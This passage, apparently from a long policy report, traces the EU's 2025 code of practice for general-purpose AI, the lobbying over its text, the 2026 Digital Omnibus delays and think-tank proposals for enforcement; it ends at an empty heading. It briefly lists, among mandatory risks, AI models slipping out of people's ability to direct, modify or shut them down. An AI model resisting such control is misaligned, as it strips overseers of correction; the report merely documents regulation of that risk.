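Both writers were well placed to hear of such contacts. Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director responsible for fundamental rights, had retired that year, and Amin Oueslati worked on the AI Act at The Future Society. Both also wanted a strict code. They made the charge without naming the companies, dating the meetings or citing a document or witness.

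The Commission does not appear to have answered it publicly. Its spokesman denied "structural favouring", but that was in reply to the watchdogs' April investigation, which covered the earlier rounds.

Bertuzzi's account supports part of the charge. He told Jahangir that in private meetings with providers, the Commission had suggested a grace period for signatories, and that it acknowledged this only after the press revealed it. These private talks about enforcement do not prove that anyone received the text early. Jahangir also mentioned a group of members of Parliament who accused the Commission of allowing last-minute removals of public transparency provisions and weaker rules on assessing and reducing risk. The March and July texts show what changed but not who asked for each change.

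### The demands and the final text

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper from the German parliament's lobby register with no named author, sets out industry's requests for the closing round. The human rights group WITNESS had objected in March to a retreat from outside evaluation, a narrow definition of systemic risk and weaker protection of human rights. The table compares the main demands with the final text.

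| Demand | Who made it | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Make risks to fundamental rights mandatory again | Rights-focused groups, The Future Society, Pour Demain and negotiators of the Act | Partly met: providers must consider them, but may find that they are not systemic |
| Take harmful manipulation off the mandatory list | Lobby paper | Not met |
| Require external evaluation before release | Most experts in the survey co-written by FLI, and WITNESS | Partly met: required, with two exemptions |
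| Make external evaluation voluntary | Lobby paper | Not met |
| Write whistleblower protection into the code | Several kinds of participants | Dropped as a separate commitment; now only an example of good practice |
| Publish safety frameworks and model reports | Civil society groups, including WITNESS, which sought stronger disclosure | Partly met: summaries, where necessary |
| Drop the reporting of near misses | Lobby paper | Partly met: only near misses connected to a serious incident |
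| Set a numerical risk tolerance | SaferAI | Not met: providers choose their own criteria |

### The four mandatory risks and fundamental rights

Under the final text, every provider of a model with systemic risk must assess four risks, whatever it thinks of their relevance:

- that the model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or contributes to such an accident;
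- that people lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model;
- that it enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- that it enables harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The lobby paper had argued that manipulation depends mostly on the product built with a model, and that the Act already bans manipulative AI systems. The chairs kept manipulation on the list. Their definition of it mentions threats to democratic processes and fundamental rights, so a small part of what rights-focused groups wanted became mandatory.

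The other rights risks go through a longer procedure. In March they were on a list for "potential consideration". Negotiators of the Act protested in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that making assessment of these risks voluntary "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement". In July Samwald and colleagues told providers to start from five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights. Providers list the risks of each type that their model could pose, drawing on examples such as discrimination, loss of privacy and child sexual abuse material. They then consider the nature and sources of these risks to decide which are systemic. Those risks must go through the same cycle of assessment and mitigation as the four mandatory ones.

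In the hiring example, the provider would have to consider the risk that its model marks down applicants with foreign names, but could still conclude that this risk is not systemic. The final text repeats the Act's condition that a systemic risk must be "specific to high-impact capabilities", and much weaker models discriminate too. The chairs could hardly have dropped this condition, because it is set by law. The digital rights group CDT had criticized it in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) for adding a second requirement. A model must first be advanced enough for the upper tier, and then the risk must come from what makes it advanced.

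The new procedure does leave a record, because a provider must describe in its report to the AI Office how it identified its model's risks. Officials can then ask why it excluded discrimination. A provider must also report any serious incident that infringes fundamental rights obligations, within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. In December the chairs had left fundamental rights out of their examples of serious incidents.

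### External evaluation and its exemptions

The requirement for external evaluation was in doubt until late in the process. *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that there had been discussions about removing it, but the final version kept it. Qualified evaluators who are independent of the provider must test the model for each systemic risk before release, unless one of two exemptions applies.

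The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, the reference model. Suppose a company released a large model in early 2025 and plans a cheaper version for the autumn. To avoid outside testing for cyberattacks, it must meet three conditions:

- it foresees no materially different way in which the new model could contribute to a cyberattack;
- the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant state-of-the-art benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk;
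- it knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

The company makes this comparison separately for each risk. If the cheaper version turned out to be much better at biology, the company would still need outside evaluators for the biological weapons risk.

A new model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors does not qualify for this exemption, which therefore mainly benefits smaller or slightly altered models. The exemption's weak point is the choice of reference model. A model that was on the market before the code came out can serve as the reference without having gone through the code's assessment or any outside testing, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

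The second exemption applies when a provider cannot find a qualified evaluator. The provider must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must treat the lack of outside testing as added uncertainty when it assesses the risk. The code requires evaluators to have secure working practices and expertise in the risk. If few organizations meet that standard, providers may use this exemption often. Providers must justify their use of either exemption to the AI Office.

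The lobby paper had proposed encouraging outside evaluation rather than requiring it, and only when a model posed additional risk, the provider lacked its own expertise, and a qualified assessor was available. The chairs made outside evaluation a duty, with exemptions based on the first and third conditions. They did not exempt providers for having in-house expertise, which large providers could nearly always claim.

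The chairs also gave outside researchers more specific rights after a model's release. Unless the similarity exemption applies, a provider must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Like the December draft, the final text includes a safe harbour against legal action. A provider normally cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

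Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomed the code's requirement for external evaluations but wanted future versions to give more detailed guidance on them. WITNESS was less consistent, welcoming independent red-teaming and outside audits but regretting the lack of "a more robust third‑party evaluation requirement".

### Whistleblowers, publication and security

Whistleblower protection weakened the most in the final round. Samwald and colleagues replaced the March draft's promise not to retaliate with a duty to promote "a healthy risk culture". Not retaliating is now one of seven examples of what such a culture might look like, so a company could point to the others instead.

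The publication rules changed less. The July text still requires publication only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks, but it specifies that companies must then publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports. Companies may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. They do not have to publish a summary of the report on a model that is similarly safe or safer. Comparing the two commitments therefore does not clearly confirm the members' complaint about public transparency, though it does not rule out that an unpublished version went further.

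Their complaint about weaker mitigation is better supported. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required providers to protect their models to at least RAND's security level 3 or an equivalent, and to work towards higher levels. The final code, published in July, lets providers set their own security goal, but that goal must still cover insiders and capable non-state attackers.

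The lobby paper had also asked the chairs to drop an assessment that providers would have submitted four weeks after notifying the AI Office of a model, often before training had finished. The final text omits the assessment but requires providers to have their general framework in place by the same four-week deadline, and to review it at least once a year after a model is on the market.

The code's copyright terms, by contrast, became stricter in one respect. The March draft asked companies to make "best efforts" to obey machine-readable opt-outs other than robots.txt. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, quotes later wording that requires companies to "identify and comply with" these opt-outs.

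Compared with the third draft, published in March, the final text favored companies more on whistleblowing, near misses and security, but it also restored some of what rights-focused groups had lost in that draft.

### The verdicts

Bertuzzi told Jahangir that "no one is happy" with the result. He thought civil society was mildly satisfied, rightsholders less so and model providers least of all.

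WITNESS called the final version more balanced than the drafts and welcomed its clearer approach to systemic risk. It remained concerned that the Commission had put companies' interests ahead of civil society's requests on fundamental rights. WITNESS also credited the code with "publicly accessible documentation" of how models are built. That overstates the safety chapter, which requires companies to give the detailed description of a model's architecture only to the AI Office, and only on request.

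In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, written for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, Torchio and Goodger (2025) considered it "of the utmost importance" that companies follow the code. They also wanted to start a discussion of "necessary amendments" for future revisions.

The members of Parliament who co-chair the working group monitoring the Act welcomed the completed code on 16 July, according to Marcelin and Apraxine, but the members Jahangir mentioned objected to the late changes.

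The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) said the code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers", as IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025) reported. Marcelin and Apraxine found that some representatives of large technology companies thought the measures went beyond the Act, but others saw the final version as an improvement.

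### Who signed

On 1 August, one day before the duties began, the AI Office and the AI Board published their assessment that the code was adequate. The AI Office also published a list of signatories. By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole code. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

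Mistral was among the first to announce that it would sign. It and Aleph Alpha had opposed binding rules for foundation models in 2023.

Meta, which develops the Llama models, refused to sign the code. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, it had already announced this decision in February 2025. That was before the third draft came out, so the wording of the final text cannot have been the original reason. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either.

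xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Bertuzzi had warned in July that partial signatures could undermine the code. If every major provider left out the copyright chapter, for example, that chapter would mean little in practice. He expected the Commission to allow such choices only as a last resort, to save face if too few companies signed. In the event, xAI is the only company listed as having signed just part of the code.

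### Why signatures gave companies bargaining power

The code was voluntary, and the Commission needed companies to sign it. Bertuzzi described how opinion in Brussels had shifted over the previous year, from pride in regulating technology to fear that regulation was holding Europe back. The Commission wanted to show that the AI Act did not hinder innovation, and a long list of signatories would be the best evidence, especially while industry was calling for a delay. Nemitz and Oueslati complained that signatures had become "the currency of the Code's success".

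This gave companies a reason to express doubts before the text was final, whatever they meant to do afterwards. They had little to lose and might win a concession, and the Commission could not easily tell a bluff from a real threat. Refusals by Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would have mattered far more than a small company's, because they would have left the code covering few of the models it was written for. Bertuzzi thought the drafters were under "immense political pressure".

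The bargaining also covered enforcement. The chairs controlled the text, but the Commission could offer signatories more lenient treatment during the first year, as it did with the grace period. Bertuzzi said companies that didn't sign would have "a target" on their backs. The Commission could send them questions early and open an investigation as soon as its powers began in August 2026. Bertuzzi was unsure that it would do this, because it had not enforced its other digital laws very aggressively.

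Nemitz and Oueslati believed that the Commission was underestimating the strength of its position, because companies that refused to sign would still have to comply with the Act and would find it harder to prove that they did. They added, speculatively, that American courts might treat ignoring the code as negligence. They also cited past complaints that had proved unfounded. Google once said it could not handle requests under the "right to be forgotten", but now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. Such cases are a reason to be sceptical when companies call a rule unworkable, but Nemitz and Oueslati chose examples in which the companies turned out to be wrong.

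Nemitz and Oueslati also argued that the Commission could make the code, or a stricter version of it, the official basis for judging all providers, even if none of them signed it. The law allowed this at the time, but Marcelin and Apraxine point out that a committee of experts from the member states could have blocked it. Governments were already worried about competitiveness, so the threat was probably weaker than Nemitz and Oueslati supposed.

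The final text suggests that the companies had real but limited bargaining power. They got changes on several points that mattered to them, although no published document shows that threatening not to sign produced any of these changes. The chairs did not concede on external evaluation, one of industry's main targets, but Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI still signed the code.

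## The campaign to pause the rules and its opponents, 2025–2026

During 2025, European executives and several governments called for a pause in the AI Act, while the US administration attacked its code of practice. In July 2026 the EU delayed its rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software and medical devices, but did not change the dates for general-purpose AI models.

### American pressure on the code

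US Vice President JD Vance criticized "excessive" EU regulation in February 2025, the month of the international AI summit in Paris, according to The Sun Malaysia's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*. Meta refused to sign the code the same month. The members of Parliament who wrote to Virkkunen in March already feared that the EU would weaken its rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration, according to Fortune (2025).

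In April the US Mission to the EU sent a letter to the Commission and several European governments. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025), in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*, reported that the Mission opposed adopting the code in its current form. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025) gave the same account, and the Commission confirmed receiving the letter. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* quoted the phrase "excessively burdensome" from Bloomberg's reporting and presented the Mission as wanting the code withdrawn, a stronger demand.

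In all three accounts, the target was the code rather than the law. Withdrawing the code would have left companies with the same duties but less guidance.

American companies stayed in the talks after their government left. An EU official told Euronews (2025) in May that the companies were "very proactive" and that the change of administration had not altered their attitude. The official had a reason to sound confident, but most of the large American developers did sign the code that summer.

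### The call for a two-year pause

Poland, which held the Council presidency, raised the idea of a pause with the other governments in early June. The Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*, and Virkkunen was willing to consider some form of postponement. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission hints at delaying the AI Act* (2025) reported that enforcement dates for the remaining rules now looked uncertain.

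On 30 June, 33 founders and investors of European start-ups published an open letter that called the code "incomplete" and said "companies cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form". MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025), which appears to describe the same letter, notes that the signatories cited Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, who had argued that Europe could fall behind in technology if it continued to introduce the Act under these conditions.

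The best-known appeal followed on 3 July. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) reports that 46 top executives backed it, including those of Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, though other reports give slightly different numbers. They asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen for a two-year "clock-stop". Kroet's *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (2025) reports that the pause would have covered both the high-risk duties due in August 2026 and the GPAI duties due in August 2025, then only 30 days away.

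Most of the companies she and The Star name build aircraft, cars or machines, or run airlines. The high-risk rules could affect them directly, but few of them develop general-purpose models. A GPAI pause might have hurt some of them. For example, a carmaker that bought a language model for its vehicles would have waited two more years for a legal right to information about the model's capabilities and limitations. Mistral, by contrast, would have had more time before the rules applied to its own models.

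### Rules without standards

The executives' best argument was that a company cannot comply with a rule until it knows what compliance means. The Act sets its high-risk requirements in general terms and relies on harmonised standards for the detail. From August 2026, the hiring-software firm described earlier would have had to check its data for bias, reach an appropriate level of accuracy and make human oversight possible. Without a standard, it would have had to guess how much bias testing was enough, and it might have had to rebuild its product when the standard came out. It also could not have asked the national authority for guidance in countries that had not yet designated one.

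Makers of medical devices faced a harder obstacle because many of their products need a certificate from a notified body, and governments were also late in designating these bodies for AI. A manufacturer with a safe, thoroughly documented device could still be unable to sell it because no one had the power to certify it.

The argument also had some force for GPAI models in early July 2025. Lawmakers had written in a recital to the Act (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) that codes of practice should be ready by 2 May so that providers could demonstrate compliance on time. That plan allowed three months between the code and the start of the duties, but two of them had passed without a published code when the executives wrote.

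### The replies

Supporters of the rules began organizing before the executives' letter came out. On 25 June the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and more than 40 other academics and civil society organizations wrote to von der Leyen. They warned that the main providers had "drastically scaled back transparency" and were testing models less rigorously before release. According to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*, they asked for mandatory third-party testing and an AI safety unit of 100 people. They also argued, as FLI and ALLAI had in 2022, that weaker rules for large providers would shift the compliance burden to start-ups and other small companies. ALLAI's *Open Letter* reports that its president, Catelijne Muller, signed what seems to be the same appeal. She compared companies that say they cannot innovate within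 the rules to a carmaker complaining that it has to fit brakes.

A broader coalition wrote to Virkkunen and two other commissioners on 9 July. The digital rights groups ECNL, CDT Europe and European Digital Rights (EDRi) drafted the letter with the consumer organization BEUC, according to ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025). Nine individual experts and 43 organizations signed it, including Access Now, Amnesty International, Article 19 and Corporate Europe Observatory. The Future Society was the only one of the six policy groups to sign.

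EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) opposed delaying any part of the law. The signatories worried mainly about what would happen once lawmakers reopened it. The Commission had presented an earlier package of amendments to corporate sustainability laws as simplification, but they thought it had gone far beyond that and gutted the laws. The Commission had also recently withdrawn a proposal on liability for harm caused by AI. The signatories asked for a full impact assessment before any change.

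They also held industry mainly responsible for the missing standards, and so called it "especially regrettable" that industry should use them as a reason for delay. They offered little evidence for blaming industry beyond a reference to Corporate Europe Observatory's research on corporate influence over standard-setting. Even if they were right about the standards, governments were responsible for designating the authorities and assessment bodies, and the hiring firm had no control over either.

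The reply that dealt most directly with GPAI models, Caroli and Uuk's *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (2025), came out on 10 July, a few hours before the Commission published the code. Laura Caroli had advised Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, and Risto Uuk led FLI's work on EU policy. They argued that the executives had confused the voluntary code with the law, whose start date companies had known since 2024.

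They added that the code was practically finished. On 3 July, the day of the executives' letter, participants in the drafting had seen an overview of the final text at the closing plenary. Providers would then have another year before the Commission could fine them. Only a handful had models with systemic risk, and many of these had already published safety frameworks under voluntary commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, had acknowledged during the Paris summit that the code largely matched good industry practice.

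The GPAI rules differed from the high-risk rules in the way Caroli and Uuk described. A GPAI provider needs no certificate from a notified body, and it deals with the AI Office, which already existed, instead of 27 national authorities. But their argument was weaker before the code came out, because Article 55 is so brief that a company could truthfully say in early July that it did not know what the AI Office would accept.

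The claim that companies already did much of what the code required also needs qualifying. SaferAI gave company frameworks low ratings later that year, which suggests that a company could publish a framework without being ready for the code. The ratings do not prove that the companies were unable to follow it.

Not all members of the European Parliament rejected a delay. Michael McNamara, an Irish member, told a conference that one would be "acceptable", but he worried that a long delay would take away the momentum the law needed to work.

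### The Commission's refusal

The Commission answered the executives on 4 July, one day after their letter. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that "there is no grace period, there is no pause", according to IAPP.

His refusal applied only to the legal deadlines. The day before, Regnier had told Kroet that the AI Board was discussing when companies should implement the code, with the end of 2025 as one possibility. Another spokesperson said "all options remain open" for the simplification package due later in the year. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* included the words "at this stage" in its headline.

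Some lawyers took the refusal as final. King & Spalding told clients in *No ‘Stop the Clock’ For the EU AI Act* (2025) that the EU would not let its simplification agenda delay a flagship law, and that any other signal would have been "politically unbearable". Less than five months later, the Commission proposed delaying much of the Act.

Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness had become a guide for the Commission, called the Act "a source of uncertainty" on 16 September. He wanted a pause while officials assessed the Act's possible drawbacks, according to Kroet and Genovese (2025).

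### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a regulation to amend the Act. In the explanatory memorandum it cited the problems that companies had raised with the high-risk rules: late standards, late guidance, and delays in designating authorities and assessment bodies. It proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support, with the duties applying no later than 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It noted that the GPAI duties already applied and did not propose to suspend them.

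The Commission estimated that the whole package could save businesses and administrations about €297 million to €433 million. It did not carry out an impact assessment, saying that the amendments were technical and left no real policy options to compare. That reasoning is hard to accept for the delay, because lawmakers could have compared a short delay with a long one, and its length determines how long employers may use hiring software that nobody has had to check for bias.

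The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Parliament adopted its own by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. Parliament's version turned the Commission's two latest possible start dates into fixed ones, so the duties would not begin earlier even if the standards were ready. Fixed dates let companies plan, and they also remove an incentive to delay the standards for anyone who helps write them and would like the law to start later.

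That spring the negotiators met for what they expected to be the last trilogue, but separated after hours of talks without a deal. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* summarizes Politico's account of the dispute, which was over machinery and medical devices rather than GPAI models. The centre-right group in Parliament, with German support, wanted these products to follow the safety laws of their own sectors instead of the AI Act. The centre-left and several governments opposed this. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz had pushed for the change, but his Social Democratic coalition partners wrote to their colleagues in the European Parliament asking them to resist it.

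Without a deal, the original high-risk duties would have begun on 2 August. The eventual compromise moved machinery to its own sectoral law, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. Medical devices stayed under the Act, but the Commission can limit duties that overlap with the sector's own rules. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original duties would have begun.

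### What moved and what did not

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduce the amended provisions on dates.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
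| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for new GPAI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for GPAI models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |

The executives had asked for a two-year pause on both sets of rules. They got a delay of 16 months for high-risk uses and 12 months for regulated products, but none for GPAI models. The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the Omnibus does not suspend or defer the GPAI duties.

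GPAI providers did not escape the amendments altogether. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers made several changes that concern them:

- The AI Office became the sole supervisor of most AI systems built on a GPAI model by the same corporate group, even if one subsidiary trains the model and another sells the product. It also gained powers over AI in very large online platforms and search engines.
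- A company that supplies an AI model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. This covers the developer of the model behind the hiring software, but it belongs to the delayed high-risk chapter.
- Model providers may use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias if other data will not do and they meet strict safeguards. They have no duty to look for bias under this provision.
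- The Commission lost the option of giving a code "general validity", which lawmakers considered unnecessary for a document with limited legal effect. This removed the legal lever that Nemitz and Oueslati had urged the Commission to use against companies that refused to sign.

Rights-focused groups also gained something from the Omnibus, which they had opposed. In 2025 they had failed to get child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images onto the code's main list of systemic risks. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus bans AI systems that are intended to produce such material, or that lack adequate safeguards and can readily produce it. The ban applies to systems rather than models, but it is stricter than the risk assessment the groups had requested.

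### Why the GPAI dates held

Advocacy alone does not explain why lawmakers treated the two sets of rules differently. The 43 organizations had opposed any delay, but Parliament still voted by more than ten to one to delay the high-risk rules. FLI and the scientists who wrote in June also defended the GPAI rules. But the Commission refused a pause on 4 July, before the coalition's letter and Caroli and Uuk's article, so of these appeals only the June letter could have influenced that decision.

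The GPAI duties were harder to suspend because they had already begun. By November 2025 many providers had signed the code and started to adapt, and a pause would have rewarded those that had waited. Yet lawmakers did change other duties already in force. Since February 2025 companies had had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and the Omnibus reduced this to a duty to support staff in learning. The early start of the GPAI duties also does not explain why lawmakers did not postpone the Commission's enforcement powers. These were due to start on 2 August 2026, the same day as the first high-risk duties, and lawmakers could have postponed both in the same article.

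Industry had partly accepted the code. On 3 July 2025 Mistral asked for a two-year pause, but it was then one of the first companies to announce that it would sign, which suggests that it could manage without the pause. Meta had not signed, and during the 2026 negotiations some lobbyists still wanted to extend the pause to GPAI models, until at least August 2028. They had few visible allies, since the main dispute was over machines and medical devices, where many more European companies had interests at stake.

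Concern about cyberattacks may also have made a pause in the GPAI rules less attractive by then. Around the time of the failed trilogue, Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing about Mythos, a model the company had held back for fear that it could exploit software vulnerabilities. The invitation came too late to affect the Commission's proposal, but members who were questioning a developer about cyberattacks had little reason to add a pause in the rules for such models.

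The most likely explanation is that the case for delay no longer fitted GPAI models. The Commission justified the Omnibus by pointing to missing standards, authorities and assessment bodies. By November 2025, GPAI providers had a code and a single supervisor and did not need a certificate, so they could not easily name anything they were still waiting for. If the code had collapsed in July, as some of its critics wanted, the executives' argument would have applied to GPAI models too. The policy groups that kept working on the code despite considering it too weak may therefore have helped protect the dates, though the chairs who finished it and the companies that signed it did more.

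## Centre for Future Generations, Pour Demain and Interface on implementation and enforcement

The Digital Omnibus did not change the dates for the GPAI rules, so the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 as planned. Since 2024, Interface, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations had each questioned whether the office would have the staff and expertise to use those powers.

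### Interface

Interface works mainly through policy briefs. The group, then called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, published one by Pegah Maham and Sabrina Küspert in July 2023, a month into the trilogues. It covers nine risks of general-purpose AI in three categories.

| Category | Risks | Source of the risks |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | Discrimination; misinformation and privacy violations; accidents | Developers cannot fully predict or control a model's behaviour |
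| Misuse | Cybercrime; biosecurity threats; politically motivated misuse | The same abilities serve good and bad purposes |
| Systemic risks | Concentrated economic power and inequality; uniform values; change too fast for society to adapt | A few companies supply models that everyone comes to use |

The Act uses "systemic" differently from Maham and Küspert, and its systemic risks include cyberattacks and biological weapons, which they counted as misuse. The risks they called systemic, such as disruption of the labour market, never became mandatory in the code, although the chairs once listed reliance on a small number of models among the risks to consider.

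Maham and Küspert did not expect the Act to address every risk on their map, so they also suggested public education, redistribution, industrial policy and international agreements. This was sensible, because a provider can repair a model that leaks personal data but can hardly prevent unemployment. The map had little traceable effect on the code. The code does require providers to assess the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons, but many other groups were worried about those too.

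Interface turned to enforcement a week after the final code came out. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) argued that the AI Office would have to hire technical experts, withstand pressure from the US administration and update the code on a regular schedule. Soder and Prović hoped that the companies' incident logs and risk assessments would provide the first evidence of which precautions work.

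Soder and Prović also thought the FLOP threshold covered too many models. They said the code's drafters meant the strictest rules to apply to 5 to 15 providers at any time, but about 33 models had already passed the threshold. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one provider can have several models above the threshold. A month later, Farrell and Emborg estimated that there were 11 such providers, so in mid-2025 the threshold was working roughly as intended. Soder and Prović's argument was stronger as a concern about the future, because training runs keep growing.

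Farrell and Emborg listed whistleblower protection among the things signatories must ensure. Soder and Prović were more precise, pointing out that the final code only refers to the EU's whistleblowing directive, which probably would not protect an employee in the United States.

### Pour Demain

Pour Demain publishes much of its work with partners. Jimmy Farrell, its co-lead on EU AI policy, wrote the explainer on the code with Tekla Emborg of FLI to help companies work out which rules apply to them. The explainer covers when a company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider itself, which determines whom the AI Office can hold responsible. Under the Commission's guidelines, this normally happens only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A firm that adjusted a language model to rank job applications would use far less, so the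 original developer would remain the provider.

Pour Demain also signed the coalition's 2025 letter on fundamental rights. The request partly succeeded, but so many others had made it that Pour Demain cannot be credited with the result.

Pour Demain's staff also contribute to other organizations' work. In their September 2025 brief for the European Policy Centre, Torchio and Goodger thanked experts from Pour Demain and FLI for "valuable contributions". The brief asked the AI Office to recruit more technical staff and to require interim model reports before release. It also called for whistleblower protection to be restored. The acknowledgement does not identify who suggested what, but the contributions mean that the brief is not fully independent support for the positions of Pour Demain and FLI.

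In spring 2026 Farrell compared the British and European responses to Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong hacking abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of his article, the UK's AI Security Institute published extensive tests of these abilities within six days. The British approach depended on Anthropic's goodwill, whereas the AI Act gave the AI Office a legal basis for oversight if the company planned to offer the model in the EU. Farrell recommended combining British expertise with the EU's legal powers.

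Pour Demain returned to enforcement in November 2026 in an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of state and government. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Pour Demain wrote the letter with The Future Society and CeSIA, a French AI safety organization, and that two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They wanted the Commission to follow up its information requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also asked for the means to verify what companies report, such as the computation they use. Verification matters because a provider mostly determines for itself whether its model has passed the FLOP threshold.

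### The Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations was the most critical of the AI Office. In 2024, it warned that the Act could become a "paper tiger" and that the new office looked like "a rebranding of existing units". Private companies offered up to ten times as much for technical posts, so the Centre wanted the office to pay experts more, even if this created large pay differences among its staff. It recommended that the office focus first on the models trained with the most computation while it was short of staff. The Centre also wanted a foresight unit, which would use trends in computing to predict what officials would need to test next.

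Some of this has since happened in another form. The code requires external evaluation before release, with exemptions, and in November 2026 the AI Office presented its advisers with a review of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. But the Centre had also wanted an outside check before development begins, which the code does not require. Other groups had also campaigned for external evaluation.

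Much of the Centre for Future Generations' work, unlike the enforcement proposals of Interface and Pour Demain, is about building advanced AI in Europe. It proposed a "CERN for AI", a public institution named after the European physics laboratory, to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. In a submission to the Commission, it argued that RAISE, the EU's planned resource for AI in science, could become that institution's research hub if the Commission designed RAISE well.

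The Centre may have influenced the details of RAISE, but Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had already proposed a CERN-like research council in her political guidelines, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a comment from the British security think tank RUSI.

In its policy options for Europe, the Centre for Future Generations also called for a single framework for EU capital markets, more AI experts in government, and research to make models harder to misuse. Another of its reports lists ten technologies the EU should invest in for its security, three of them in advanced AI. A publicly funded laboratory would complicate enforcement, however, because if it trained a model above the FLOP threshold, the Commission would have to supervise a provider the EU had paid for.

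The Centre for Future Generations also tracks how the EU enforces its digital laws. Its *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) recorded fines of €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta under the Digital Markets Act, which showed that the Commission would penalize large American companies. Its *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) identified gaps in the rules. The AI Act leaves military AI largely unregulated, and the Digital Services Act covers AI harms on platforms but not those from standalone chatbots.

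### Where they disagree

All three groups want a stronger AI Office, but they differ over the FLOP threshold. Soder and Prović called it "a crude proxy" and wanted the Commission to clarify the scope so that the strictest rules covered only a handful of frontier models. The Centre had praised the threshold in 2024 and suggested that the office begin with the largest models. The Centre's approach needs no change in the law, but some companies would have duties that nobody checked for years. Interface's approach would exempt those companies from these duties, but it could leave out a smaller model with dangerous abilities.

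The Centre also differs from some safety-focused groups over models that anyone can download. It hoped that research on preventing misuse would reduce "pressure for restrictive governance" of such models. FLI's 2023 plan would have barred any model without an outside certificate from the market. FLI's caution is easier to justify for models with dangerous abilities, because a developer cannot recall a model that others have copied.

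Interface's risk map is closer to the concerns of rights-focused groups than SaferAI's work on risk management is. It includes discrimination and concentrated economic power alongside cyberattacks, but does not indicate which a regulator with limited staff should tackle first.

### Staff and expertise

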